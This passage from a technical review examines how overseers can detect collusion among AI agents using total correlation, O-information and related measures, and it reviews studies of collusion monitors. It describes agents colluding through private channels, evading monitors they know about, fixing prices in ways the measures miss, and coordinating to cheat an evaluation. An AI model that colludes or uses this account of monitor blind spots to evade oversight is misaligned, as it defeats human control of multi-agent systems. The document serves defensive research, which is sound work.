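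The overseer can also use the spectral cut from the previous section to find a candidate split, then check it with the grouping formula. All of these methods put each agent in one group or in nested groups, but Berg and colleagues expect that coalitions in larger populations may overlap.

### Leaving out one agent at a time

The overseer can also delete one agent's column and recompute the total correlation. By the chain from the first section, with that agent placed last, the drop is exactly the mutual information between the agent and all the others:

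TC(all agents) − TC(all except i) = I(Xᵢ; all the others).

For 20 agents, re-estimating total correlation with each agent's column deleted in turn takes 20 more estimates. Deleting a column leaves the other agents' recorded choices unchanged, so it is not the same as removing that agent from the market.

The drop in total correlation when an agent is removed identifies a ringleader if the followers are imperfect. Suppose A tosses a coin in every round, and B, C and D each follow A 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The total correlation is 1.59 bits. Removing A lowers it by 0.86 bits, while removing any one follower lowers it by 0.53 bits.

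Exact copies distort this ranking. If A has a twin that always makes the same choice, A's drop is 1 bit whether or not any other agent follows A, because A's choices can be read from the twin's record. Two harmless backup agents that duplicate each other would therefore rank above a ringleader without a twin. The drop also doesn't show how many agents are copies of each other. Ten agents that always agree have a total correlation of 9 bits, but each one's drop is 1 bit, the same as in a single copying pair. Leaving out two agents at a time would reveal the twin's role, but it would take 190 estimates for 20 agents.

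Leaving out agents one at a time also requires enough data to estimate the joint behaviour of the whole group. In 5,000 rounds, 20 independent agents making fair binary choices almost never repeat a combination, and neither do 19 of them. The measured joint entropy is therefore about 12.3 bits in both cases, and the plug-in estimate of the drop in total correlation from leaving out any one agent is close to 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

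### Redundancy or synergy

The same calculations show whether the group's dependence consists mainly of redundancy or synergy. Dual total correlation, mentioned earlier as a way to break ties, is

DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others).

It is the part of the joint entropy that does not belong to any single agent alone. O-information is the difference between the two measures:

O = TC − DTC.

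Rosas and colleagues, who named O-information, read total correlation as the strength of the constraints on the group and dual total correlation as the randomness its members share. O-information is the first minus the second. In simple cases one can count both. Three copying agents obey two rules (B matches A, and C matches A) and share one coin toss, so their O-information is 2 − 1 = +1 bit. Four agents under the parity rule obey one rule and share three tosses, so theirs is 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

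The drops in total correlation from leaving out each agent in turn add up to the total correlation plus the dual total correlation. O-information is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation, so it equals twice the total correlation minus the sum of those drops and requires no further estimates.

| Group of four | Drops for A, B, C, D | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | O-information |
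|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two copying pairs | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| A, B and C copy one another | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit | +1 bit |
| All four copy one another | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | +2 bits |
| Parity rule | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | −2 bits |

For n binary agents, O-information lies between −(n − 2) and n − 2 bits. Rosas and colleagues proved that only complete copying reaches the upper limit and only a parity rule reaches the lower one. They also proved that O-information adds across independent groups. The total is therefore zero for any number of separate pairs, and also when redundancy in one group cancels synergy in another. For example, three copying agents and three that follow the "differ" rule have a combined O-information of 0, although their total correlation is 3 bits.

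The sign of the O-information does not separate collusion from innocent dependence. The four traders who had no contact but followed the same market signal have an O-information of +0.52 bits. The team that assigned each job to exactly one agent and the cartel that rotated its contracts both have −0.75 bits. A clearly negative value rules out simple imitation if everyone involved is in the log. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi and colleagues proved that O-information cannot be negative if each variable depends directly on at most one earlier variable, as when every agent follows at most one other agent.

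### Whether to expect synergy in large groups

Liardi and colleagues also found that synergy dominates in most large systems chosen at random. When every joint distribution of n binary variables is equally likely, their formula gives an average O-information of about −1.6 bits for ten variables and −4.4 bits for twenty, and the average keeps falling by 0.28 bits with each added variable. Random normal distributions behave similarly. With eight variables, it took more than 1,000 draws to find one where redundancy dominated.

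The pairwise models from the previous section had higher O-information than the original distributions, which could mean either more redundancy or less synergy. The sum of total correlation and dual total correlation was lower in the fitted models, which points to lost synergy. Factor analysis, which explains many variables by a few hidden ones, also lost synergy, and the loss grew as the number of factors was reduced.

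Little of this carries over to groups of real agents. Ten agents have 1,013 subgroups of two or more, of which only 45 are pairs. A distribution drawn at random has small irregularities in all of them, so most of its structure lies in the larger subgroups. The dependence in these random distributions is also weak. For ten binary variables, total correlation averages only about 0.6 bits out of a possible 9. Real systems may also tend toward redundancy. Agents may do so because they share models and prompts, and Liardi and colleagues suggest that living things do so because redundancy makes them more robust. The result does show that an overseer who fits only pairwise models can't use them to rule out synergy.

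### Searching pairs and trios

If the log is too short to test the whole group, the overseer can test small subgroups. Two binary agents have only four joint cells and three have eight, so 200 rounds are plenty for each test. But twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, so if all the agents are independent, tests at the 5% level will flag about 10 pairs and 57 trios by chance.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For one pair and 200 rounds, the threshold is about 0.014 bits, equivalent to two agents matching in 57% of rounds. Correcting for 190 pairs raises it to 0.048 bits, or a match rate of 63%, so the correction hides only weak links. It takes more computing time with shuffled data, because testing all 1,330 pairs and trios requires p-values below about 0.00004, and therefore at least 26,599 shuffles.

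A faster method is to shuffle the whole table 1,000 times and record the highest value among all the pairs each time. A pair in the original table that exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima is unlikely to be a chance result of the search, because only 5% of shuffles produce any value that high. The trios need their own threshold, and if the overseer wants a 5% error rate for both searches together, each should use 2.5%. The overseer can also search one half of the log for suspicious pairs and trios and test only those in the other half, provided behaviour in the two halves is nearly independent.

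A single copying pair also makes all 18 trios that contain it look dependent. To find rules that really involve three agents, the overseer can look for trios whose total correlation exceeds their pairwise sum or, equivalently, whose O-information is negative. A search that stops at trios misses the four-agent parity rule, and including groups of four adds 4,845 tests.

### Connected information

Connected information, which told the dyadic and triadic groups apart, assigns total correlation to pairs, trios and larger subgroups. If Hmax(k) is the highest joint entropy the group could have, given the joint behaviour of every subgroup of k agents, the connected information of order k is

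Hmax(k − 1) − Hmax(k).

Hmax(1) is the sum of the separate entropies, and Hmax(n) is the actual joint entropy. Three copying agents have 2 bits of total correlation at order 2 and none at order 3, while the "differ" rule has its single bit at order 3.

Connected information and O-information can disagree. Suppose agents A and B each approve half of all software changes, independently, and C releases exactly those changes that both approve. The total correlation is 0.81 bits. O-information is −0.19 bits, which indicates synergy, yet connected information attributes all 0.81 bits to pairs. It does so because the pairwise records are enough to determine how all three agents behave together. They show that C releases a quarter of all changes and never releases one without A's approval or without B's. Since A and B both approve exactly a quarter, C must release every change they both approve.

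Imperfect records can move bits from one order of dependence to another, such as from pairwise to three-way. Schneidman and colleagues found that some kinds of noise add a three-way component to this approval rule and a pairwise one to the "differ" rule. If an agent missing from the log decides which of two pairwise rules the others follow, the recorded agents may also appear to have a three-way rule.

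The main drawback is computing time, because Hmax(k) generally has no simple formula beyond k = 1. For 20 binary agents, a computer has to find the distribution over more than a million combinations that matches 210 measured quantities at order 2, or 1,350 at order 3.

### Partial information decomposition and its rival definitions

Partial information decomposition divides what two agents A and B reveal about a target T, such as tomorrow's market price, into four parts:

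I(A, B; T) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

The information that A alone gives about T, I(A; T), is the redundant part plus the part unique to A, and the same holds for B. There are three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts needs a separate definition.

Definitions of redundancy disagree even about two independent coin tosses. Suppose A and B each toss a coin, and the target is a record of both results. Williams and Beer's original definition (2010) gives 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, because each coin reveals the same amount about the target. Critics objected that the coins reveal different things, so each should have 1 unique bit and nothing should be redundant. Defenders of some redundancy reply that the target is just a variable with four equally likely values, which could be labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4 with no sign that the target has two separate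 parts. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no partial information decomposition can keep all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it obeys a chain rule, and it doesn't change when the outcomes are relabelled. There is a further problem with three or more sources. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems whose parts are all identical under any decomposition of the standard type that meets its axioms, although the sources reveal different total amounts about the target.

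The number of parts also grows extremely fast with the number of sources. Matthias and colleagues give it as two less than a Dedekind number, one of a sequence of numbers from combinatorics. Two sources have 4 parts, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have more than 7.8 million. In practice, researchers decompose pairs of agents and combine the results, so they miss any synergy that needs three or more sources.

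### Ten language-model agents guessing a number

Riedl used this pairwise approach in the number-guessing experiment described earlier, in which ten agents' guesses have to add up to a hidden target. Agents that all react the same way to the feedback get stuck. Suppose the target is 57. If all ten guess 5, the sum is 50, and if all ten then guess 6, it is 60. To succeed, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

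The main experiment used GPT-4.1 in 600 games, 200 for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who volunteers as a coding mentor. The third prompt also told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

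Riedl's main measures, none of which is total correlation, were:

- the synergistic part of what two agents' current guesses reveal about both agents' next guesses
- how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess predicts on its own
- how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much of this the best pair among them misses.

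The first two measures were above their shuffled baselines overall, which Riedl takes as evidence that the groups can have synergy. On the third measure, three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error beyond the baseline only when the prompt told agents to think about others. Even then, the three agents' guesses predicted no more than the best pair's, so Riedl attributes the stability to pairwise alignment. Agents also took on more distinct roles when given personas, and more still when also told to think about others. But no prompt significantly raised the groups' success rate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction).

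The dispute about the two coins weakens the evidence for synergy between pairs. Suppose two agents never influence each other, and each stays on the same side of its equal share of the target in 90% of rounds. The decomposition splits up information about both agents' next positions, so this case is a noisy version of the two coin tosses. The synergy would be 0.53 bits under both of Riedl's definitions of redundancy. Shuffling the game in blocks of two rounds breaks half of the transitions, so the shuffled data would give about 0.14 bits, leaving 0.39 bits after subtraction. Two agents with stable habits can therefore pass the test without coordinating.

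Riedl knew that agents could produce synergy without coordinating, so he tried two further baselines. They gave contradictory results when he sorted guesses into three bins. After he removed each agent's linear trend over time, pair synergy was significant for the plain and persona prompts but not for the instruction to think about others (p = 0.991). When he subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that search mechanically instead, only that instruction gave a significant result (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers the second baseline stricter and more relevant, but a p-value of 0.025 is not significant after correction for testing three prompts.

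Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in only 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the prompt, and mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. The three larger models succeeded in 51% to 75% of games and gave stronger evidence of synergy, though not on every test. One of them, Qwen3, reasoned endlessly about what the others might be doing until Riedl added a line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. He acknowledges that the study covers a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour, and that the pairwise measure misses synergy among larger groups.

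### Synergy as a test of emergence

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) draws on this and other studies to propose a definition of emergence. Researchers often call a team of agents "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts" without defining the terms. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system should count as emergent only if its parts jointly carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Agents that are perfect copies of one another would fail this test because they can only repeat the same information.

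Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler measures would do, since partial information decomposition needs so much data and computation. They agree that simpler measures are useful and don't want to replace them, but argue that researchers need the distinction between redundancy and synergy to interpret them. They give a similar answer to the suggestion that O-information would work just as well. But that answer gives an overseer little reason to prefer partial information decomposition, because O-information already makes the distinction and needs neither a target nor a disputed definition of redundancy. However, it gives only the net balance between redundancy and synergy.

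A harder problem is that the result depends on choices the theory doesn't settle. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that researchers have to choose the parts, the target, the time scale and the definition of redundancy, and recommend justifying these choices and checking alternatives. Such choices can change the conclusions. In the three-bin results, changing the baseline reversed which prompts appeared to produce synergy.

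Another objection is that parts of a language model, teams of agents, and people working with AI are too different for one theory. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is an empirical question and offer five conjectures that researchers could test. One is that reasoning about others' minds shifts all of these systems toward synergy. They cite the guessing game as support, but its results support the conjecture only in part. In the main analysis, 37% of groups with the plain prompt had significant synergy between pairs, compared with 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups told to think about others.

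## Using it as a collusion alarm, and testing the alarm

None of these measures has a set threshold above which collusion is likely. Zero is a sensible baseline for agents with no reason to depend on one another, but honest agents that follow the same market or divide up their work also have a positive total correlation. To use total correlation as an alarm, the overseer has to know how high it is when the same agents do the same work honestly.

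### Setting the threshold from honest runs

Shuffled data can't supply this figure, because it only shows what independent agents would score. The overseer needs honest runs:

1. Collect runs of the same agents on the same tasks in which collusion is unlikely, for example because people have checked the results.
2. Divide the logs into windows of equal length, such as 200 rounds, and compute the total correlation of each window, conditional on any shared inputs in the record.
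3. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold so that only this share of honest windows exceeds it.
4. Compute the same quantity for each live window, with the same coding and the same estimator.
5. Send every window above the threshold to closer inspection.
6. Repeat the first three steps whenever the models, prompts, tools or tasks change.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a similar detector for agents that belong to different operators. It combines several signals, chiefly the mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes such as who won an auction. The paper's results are placeholders, so the design is still untested. Because neural estimates of mutual information are biased, Ghanem sets the threshold from the estimator's values on control runs, not from theoretical values. The same approach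 works for total correlation. If honest and live windows have the same length and the same number of agents, most of the bias appears in both, and the overseer doesn't have to remove it.

A low false-alarm rate requires many honest windows. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) set the alarm threshold with a standard rule. They sort the m honest values from lowest to highest and, for a false-alarm rate of α, take the value in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. With 99 windows and a rate of 1%, this is the highest honest value. The false-alarm rate then averages 1%, but it depends heavily on which 99 windows the overseer collected, and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. With 999 windows, it will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 windows. These figures assume that the windows are independent and don't overlap.

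Suppose the four traders each follow a market signal 90% of the time, and the overseer has no record of the signal. In honest windows of 200 rounds, the plug-in estimate averages 1.24 bits with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the threshold that only 1% of honest windows exceed is about 1.52 bits. If one trader starts to copy another, the average rises to 1.74 bits and about 99% of windows exceed the threshold. But if the signal becomes easier to read and honest traders follow it 95% of the time, the average rises to 1.91 bits and the alarm goes off falsely in nearly every window.

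When Mohsin and Rahman moved a detector based on hidden states from one task to another without changing its threshold, its false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Recalibrating on honest runs of the new task requires no examples of collusion, but the runs must actually be honest. If 2% of the calibration windows contain collusion and score higher than all the rest, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate will fall at the median of the collusive scores, and the alarm will miss half of all similar windows.

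### When collusion is rare

Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 windows, of which 10 contain collusion. The alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1% and detects 45% of collusive windows. It will go off about 100 times in honest windows and four or five times in collusive ones, so only about 4% of the alarms are real. An alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by 45 (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate), which raises them from 1:999 to about 1:22.

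| Alarm | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 45% detection | 100 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.1% false alarms, 24% detection | 10 | 2.4 | 19% |
| The 1% alarm, then an independent test with the same rates | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The rates in the first two rows come from a detector that Mohsin and Rahman trained on agents' hidden states. Nobody has measured these rates for total correlation, which could do better or much worse.

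The last row shows why an alarm should lead to another test and not to a penalty. The gain depends on the second test being independent of the first, so it has to be a different kind of test. Computing total correlation again in the next window won't help if an honest cause set off the alarm, because a team that divides its work in one window will probably do so in the next.

This is more pressing in large systems. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, 2022) applied Isolation Forest, an outlier-detection method, to two sets of game records with more than 170,000 players each. Flagging 1% of the players would leave more than 1,700 in each set to investigate.

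### Watching for changes

Weak collusion may never push any single window over the threshold. If it adds 0.1 bits to the traders' total correlation, that increase is smaller than the ordinary variation between windows. But the average of 16 windows has a standard deviation of only 0.03 bits, so the same increase would stand out there.

An overseer who checks repeatedly is also more likely to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence without this problem. For each window, the overseer computes a p-value from the honest runs and converts it into a factor. One conversion they list is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into a factor of 5 and a p-value of 0.5 into 0.71. The overseer multiplies the factors and raises the alarm when the product reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the overseer watches, provided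 each p-value is valid regardless of what happened in earlier windows. Three windows in a row with p = 0.01 would raise the alarm (5 × 5 × 5 = 125), as would six with p = 0.05.

The drawback is that windows without collusion shrink the product. After 100 of them, it is typically about four billionths. If the agents then began to collude, the alarm would take 15 windows with p = 0.01 to trigger, instead of three. Methods designed to find when a change happened avoid this by starting afresh. CUSUM, a common one, keeps a running total of how far each window exceeds the expected value and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Rose and colleagues left large-scale tests of sequential detection to future work.

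An overseer should also investigate a fall in total correlation, since a cartel that settles on constant conduct drives the value toward zero. Agents that know they are being monitored can also lower a detector's scores. When Mohsin and Rahman told all their agents that a monitor was examining their messages and internal states, one version of their detector caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, it caught 55%. All the scores had shifted downward, so false alarms nearly disappeared too, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost detection.

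### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have tested total correlation itself as a collusion alarm. Berg and colleagues define it but test the pairwise sum, and the other studies measure other quantities.

The closest precedent is *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022), which measures the mutual information between players' actions. For two players acting at the same moment, this equals total correlation. The paper reports that the measure indicated varying levels of collusion in repeated games of rock paper scissors, and it extends the method to poker. Rock paper scissors is an unusually favourable case, though, because predictable players lose. Good honest players therefore choose at random and independently, so almost any dependence between them is suspicious. Agents that work as a team or trade in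 one market have no such baseline of independence.

Rose and colleagues trained their classifier on the hidden states of agents in committee discussions, some of which had instructions to collude, and compared five methods of combining the results across the group. One takes the highest suspicion score, and another takes the gap between the top two agents' scores and the rest. Only one method compares the agents' hidden states directly, by measuring how similar they are within a run. Even this method does not measure statistical dependence, which concerns how the agents' behaviour varies together over many rounds.

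Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In a card game where the colluders exchanged hidden signals, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 or 1.00. Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method detected only 38% of collusive runs with the one model for which they report this figure. In the environment where agents colluded without instruction and almost never stated it explicitly, three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues note that some of those agents may simply have shown poor judgment.

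*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) tests a method closer to the idea behind total correlation, since it looks for what agents share and needs no examples of collusion. The method translates each agent's hidden states into a list of words the model is disposed to produce. For each pair of agents, it measures how much more strongly the two share certain words with each other than with the other agents. On committee tasks, its average AUROC across four models was 0.921, compared with 0.993 for the trained classifier. On tasks that gave agents different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, the AUROC fell to 0.519, which is close to guessing.

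Molinari and Bettineschi explain that honest agents in related roles also share concepts, which breaks the method's assumption that honest agents are interchangeable. They had only one observation per agent in those tasks, so roles may not account for the whole drop. Still, an alarm based on total correlation has the same problem, because ordinary division of labour makes some agents more strongly correlated than others.

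A detector can still work in a large group. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) monitored bidders in simulated auctions for unusual hidden states and for influence on other agents' actions. When all the bidders ran on one model, the AUROC stayed at 0.917 or higher in markets of up to 100 bidders. In the main experiments, it was 0.993 when all the agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when the models differed. The result for large markets doesn't apply to total correlation, because these methods measure particular agents and links, whereas the baseline total correlation among honest agents grows with the size of the group.

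### Three reasons a collusion detector can look better than it is

The high scores in this field may be due in large part to how researchers test. Mohsin and Rahman examined this with committees of three to eight agents, all instances of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the other option undetected, and colluders with partners also had a private channel. In 412 of these runs, all the colluders voted for the option they were told to push. Another 1,900 runs contained no collusion, but many were designed to look as if they did.

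When a run is scored after the vote, the votes already show whether the collusion succeeded. A rule that uses no AI and flags any run in which somebody voted for the colluders' option separates successful collusion from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that judged the discussions scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. An alarm that computes total correlation from votes or final prices could also score well only by detecting that the collusion had already worked, which a simple count of votes would show too.

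Detectors can also respond to the instruction to collude rather than the agent's decision to do so. In earlier tests, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had received such an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction, along with a note that they had declined it, and then refused in the private channel. A classifier trained by the method of Rose and colleagues couldn't tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code wasn't available, flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

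A new classifier, trained on data that included refusers, caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1% and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and recomputed the hidden states, the AUROC for colluders against refusers dropped from 1.00 to 0.61. This suggests that the classifier relied heavily on the deleted text, although some of the drop could have occurred because the deletion produced inputs unlike any in its training data. The classifier also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had the instruction but never acted on it, which again suggests that it was responding to the text rather than to collusion itself.

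To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical prompts that left the choice to them, then trained a classifier to separate colluders from refusers. With the instruction deleted, it did so with an AUROC of 0.73, so the hidden states contain some information about the decision. The best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 24% at 0.1%. More training examples didn't help. The classifier's worst false alarms came from honest agents that coordinated in private, the group an alarm based on dependence should be expected to misclassify.

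Total correlation computed from hidden states could also fail to distinguish receiving an instruction from deciding to follow it. If two agents read the same secret instruction in some runs but not in others, their hidden states will vary together across runs whether they obey or refuse.

The last problem is that a detector may beat a text-only monitor on quiet colluders because it has better access, not because its method is better. Hidden communication can leave public messages looking normal, and in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how well anyone could do from public positions alone, Mohsin and Rahman labelled which option every message supported and trained a classifier on each agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of those in which the colluders had kept quiet. Most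 of these quiet attempts failed, however, and they made up only 19% of the successful attempts.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The classifier trained with refusers still ranked these agents far above honest ones (AUROC 0.995). At its old threshold, it flagged every run with these agents, but also 21% of one set of honest runs and 28% of another. The classifier trained on free choices raised no false alarms on the honest runs but caught only 14% of the collusive ones. The classifier scored 0.50 on collusion that had arisen openly and without instruction in another group's experiment, while a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89. The three problems are well documented for instructed agents in two kinds of task, but it is less clear how detectors behave when agents decide to collude by themselves.

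### A test plan for a dependence alarm

Mohsin and Rahman turn their controls into a checklist for any collusion monitor. Most of it applies directly to total correlation, which also needs a few additions for problems specific to it.

| Include in the test | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Scores from before the outcome, for failed and successful attempts | The alarm detects only the result |
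| Honest groups that coordinate through a private channel | The alarm detects any coordination |
| Agents that receive the instruction to collude and refuse | The alarm detects a shared instruction |
| Agents with identical prompts that may join or refuse | The alarm detects the prompt and not the choice |
| Simpler measures, such as average price, match rate and group size | Total correlation adds nothing to them |
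| The best classifier anyone can train on the same log | The log contains too little for any method |
| Colluders that never vary their actions | The alarm misses fixed agreements |
| New wordings, models and tasks with the old threshold | The stated false-alarm rate doesn't hold |
| Collusion that no prompt asks for | The alarm works only on instructed agents |

The most important row is the one for honest groups that coordinate. The rotating cartel and the team that assigns each job to one agent have identical joint distributions, so no threshold on total correlation can separate them. A fair test would give matched groups the same task and private channel, and change only whether the purpose of the coordination is allowed. If the alarm goes off equally often in both, it detects coordination, and the overseer shouldn't call it a collusion detector. It could still be useful where the rules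 forbid any coordination.

The test also needs enough honest windows. With 1,900 honest runs, a 1% false-alarm rate means 19 false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate. To estimate the 0.1% rate, Mohsin and Rahman enlarged the set to 3,894 runs, but the result still rested on about four false alarms.

Total correlation is slower to detect collusion than a classifier, and this plan can't change that. A classifier scores each agent after every message, and in experiments one live version usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived. Total correlation requires a table with many rows, and each committee vote supplies only one. The overseer would have to pool dozens or hundreds of decisions by the same agents, so the alarm could reveal a lasting arrangement but would come too late to stop the first harmful vote.

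### Replacing the partner with an outsider

After an alarm, the overseer needs a test that honest teamwork doesn't trigger. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes one for agents that exchange messages. If a message's wording contains a private signal, the intended partner should react to the exact wording, while an uninvolved agent in the same position should not.

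To run the test, the overseer takes a logged prompt that the suspected partner received, replaces the other agent's message with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and has a fresh copy of the partner's model respond several times to each version. The overseer then repeats this with an outsider, which runs on the same model and sees the same public history but has none of the partner's private instructions or notes. Suppose the partner keeps its price in 90% of replies to the original message and in 30% of replies to the paraphrase, and lowers it in the others. Its behaviour has shifted by 0.6, and if the outsider's behaviour doesn't change, the gap between the two shifts is also 0.6.

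Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers. When two sellers had a private convention, the gap was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was about 0.5 when one of them also stated an intention in plain words. In three kinds of market without a private convention, it was between −0.10 and −0.01. A language model that read every seller's messages was far less useful, flagging 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody had an instruction to collude and only 6 of the 10 with the private convention alone. This comparison slightly understates the monitor's performance, because sellers with no instruction to collude still talked openly about price floors.

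The outsider controls for shared causes. It has the same underlying model and public information as the partner, so these shared factors can't easily explain why only the partner reacts. The test also indicates which agent acts on the signal. But it examines only one sender and one receiver at a time, and 20 agents form 380 ordered pairs. A measure of dependence can shorten the list of pairs to test if the private signal makes the agents' actions vary together.

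Denamganaï clearly states that the test is narrow. It can't detect signals that depend on what a message means, or collusion that needs no messages. In the markets where two sellers shared a bonus but had no private convention, the gap was near zero, as the theory predicts. The outsider runs on the same model, so a convention that comes from the model itself would affect both agents and shrink the gap. The experiments used one model and a scripted sender, and the colluders didn't know about the test.

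### Measuring the harm

An overseer can also look for collusion by measuring the harm it would cause. In 2013, *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* introduced a table that records how much colluding players gain, without assuming any particular pattern of play. Nakamura and colleagues take a similar approach to teams of language-model agents in *Colosseum*. Their basic measure is regret, the most reward the team could have earned by cooperating, minus what it did earn. If the best schedule for a hospital is worth 100 points and the agents' schedule is worth 85, the regret is 15.

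Total regret doesn't show who benefited, so Nakamura and colleagues also report the coalition's advantage over its teammates. They base this on each agent's own regret, which is the most the agent could have gained by changing only its own action.

The hospital experiments show why both numbers matter. When coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources pursued their own reward, the team's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.09. This was about the same as for honest teams, so an overseer who watched only the team's regret would have missed these coalitions, even though the colluders usually did better than their colleagues. When the same coalitions set out to damage the team's result at any cost, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. The colluders suffered as well, so an overseer who watched only their advantage over their colleagues could have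 missed the sabotage.

Regret can compensate for some failures of total correlation. Four sellers that always charge the cartel price have a total correlation of zero, but their customers pay too much, and a suitable measure of regret would reflect the overcharge. A team that divides its jobs well has a high total correlation and almost no regret. But regret alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, since incompetent agents can do as much damage as colluding ones.

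It is also much harder to compute outside an experiment, because the overseer needs a numerical objective and a good estimate of the best achievable result. Nakamura and colleagues designed their tasks to provide both, but the tasks have only a single round of decisions, and they assume that the overseer already knows which agents might form the coalition. A search for dependent agents could suggest candidates, and the overseer should then measure their advantage in new windows.

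### A cheap screen or false assurance

Computing total correlation for a few agents takes a fraction of a second and requires only a log of their actions. The overseer doesn't need access to the models, which matters when the agents belong to different companies. The overseer also doesn't need examples of collusion, which, as Molinari and Bettineschi point out, exist only for tactics that somebody anticipated. They name two recent incidents that nobody had anticipated. In July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 70,000 messages between agents that should have been isolated. In September, 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit to cheat on an evaluation.

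A dependence alarm has its best chance in such cases. Isolated agents, like good rock paper scissors players, have little honest reason to depend on one another once the overseer has accounted for their common model and task. Their baseline dependence is therefore low, and an unexplained rise means something has connected them. In a team whose job is to coordinate, the baseline is high and varies with the work, so the alarm can easily miss a small secret arrangement.

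The danger is that people will read too much into a silent alarm. With the rates from the earlier example, silence lowers the probability of collusion in a window from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800, so even an alarm with those rates would leave more than half of the original risk. If agents collude by keeping a price fixed, or in any other way that total correlation can't detect, silence doesn't lower the risk at all. An operator who cut back on human review after a quiet month would probably be less safe than one who had never installed the alarm.

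Total correlation is still worth running as a collusion alarm because it takes few resources, particularly among agents that are supposed to work separately, as long as investigators use its alarms only to decide where to look first. The absence of an alarm shouldn't be a reason to look less. Any further use would require the tests in the table above, which nobody has yet run on total correlation.
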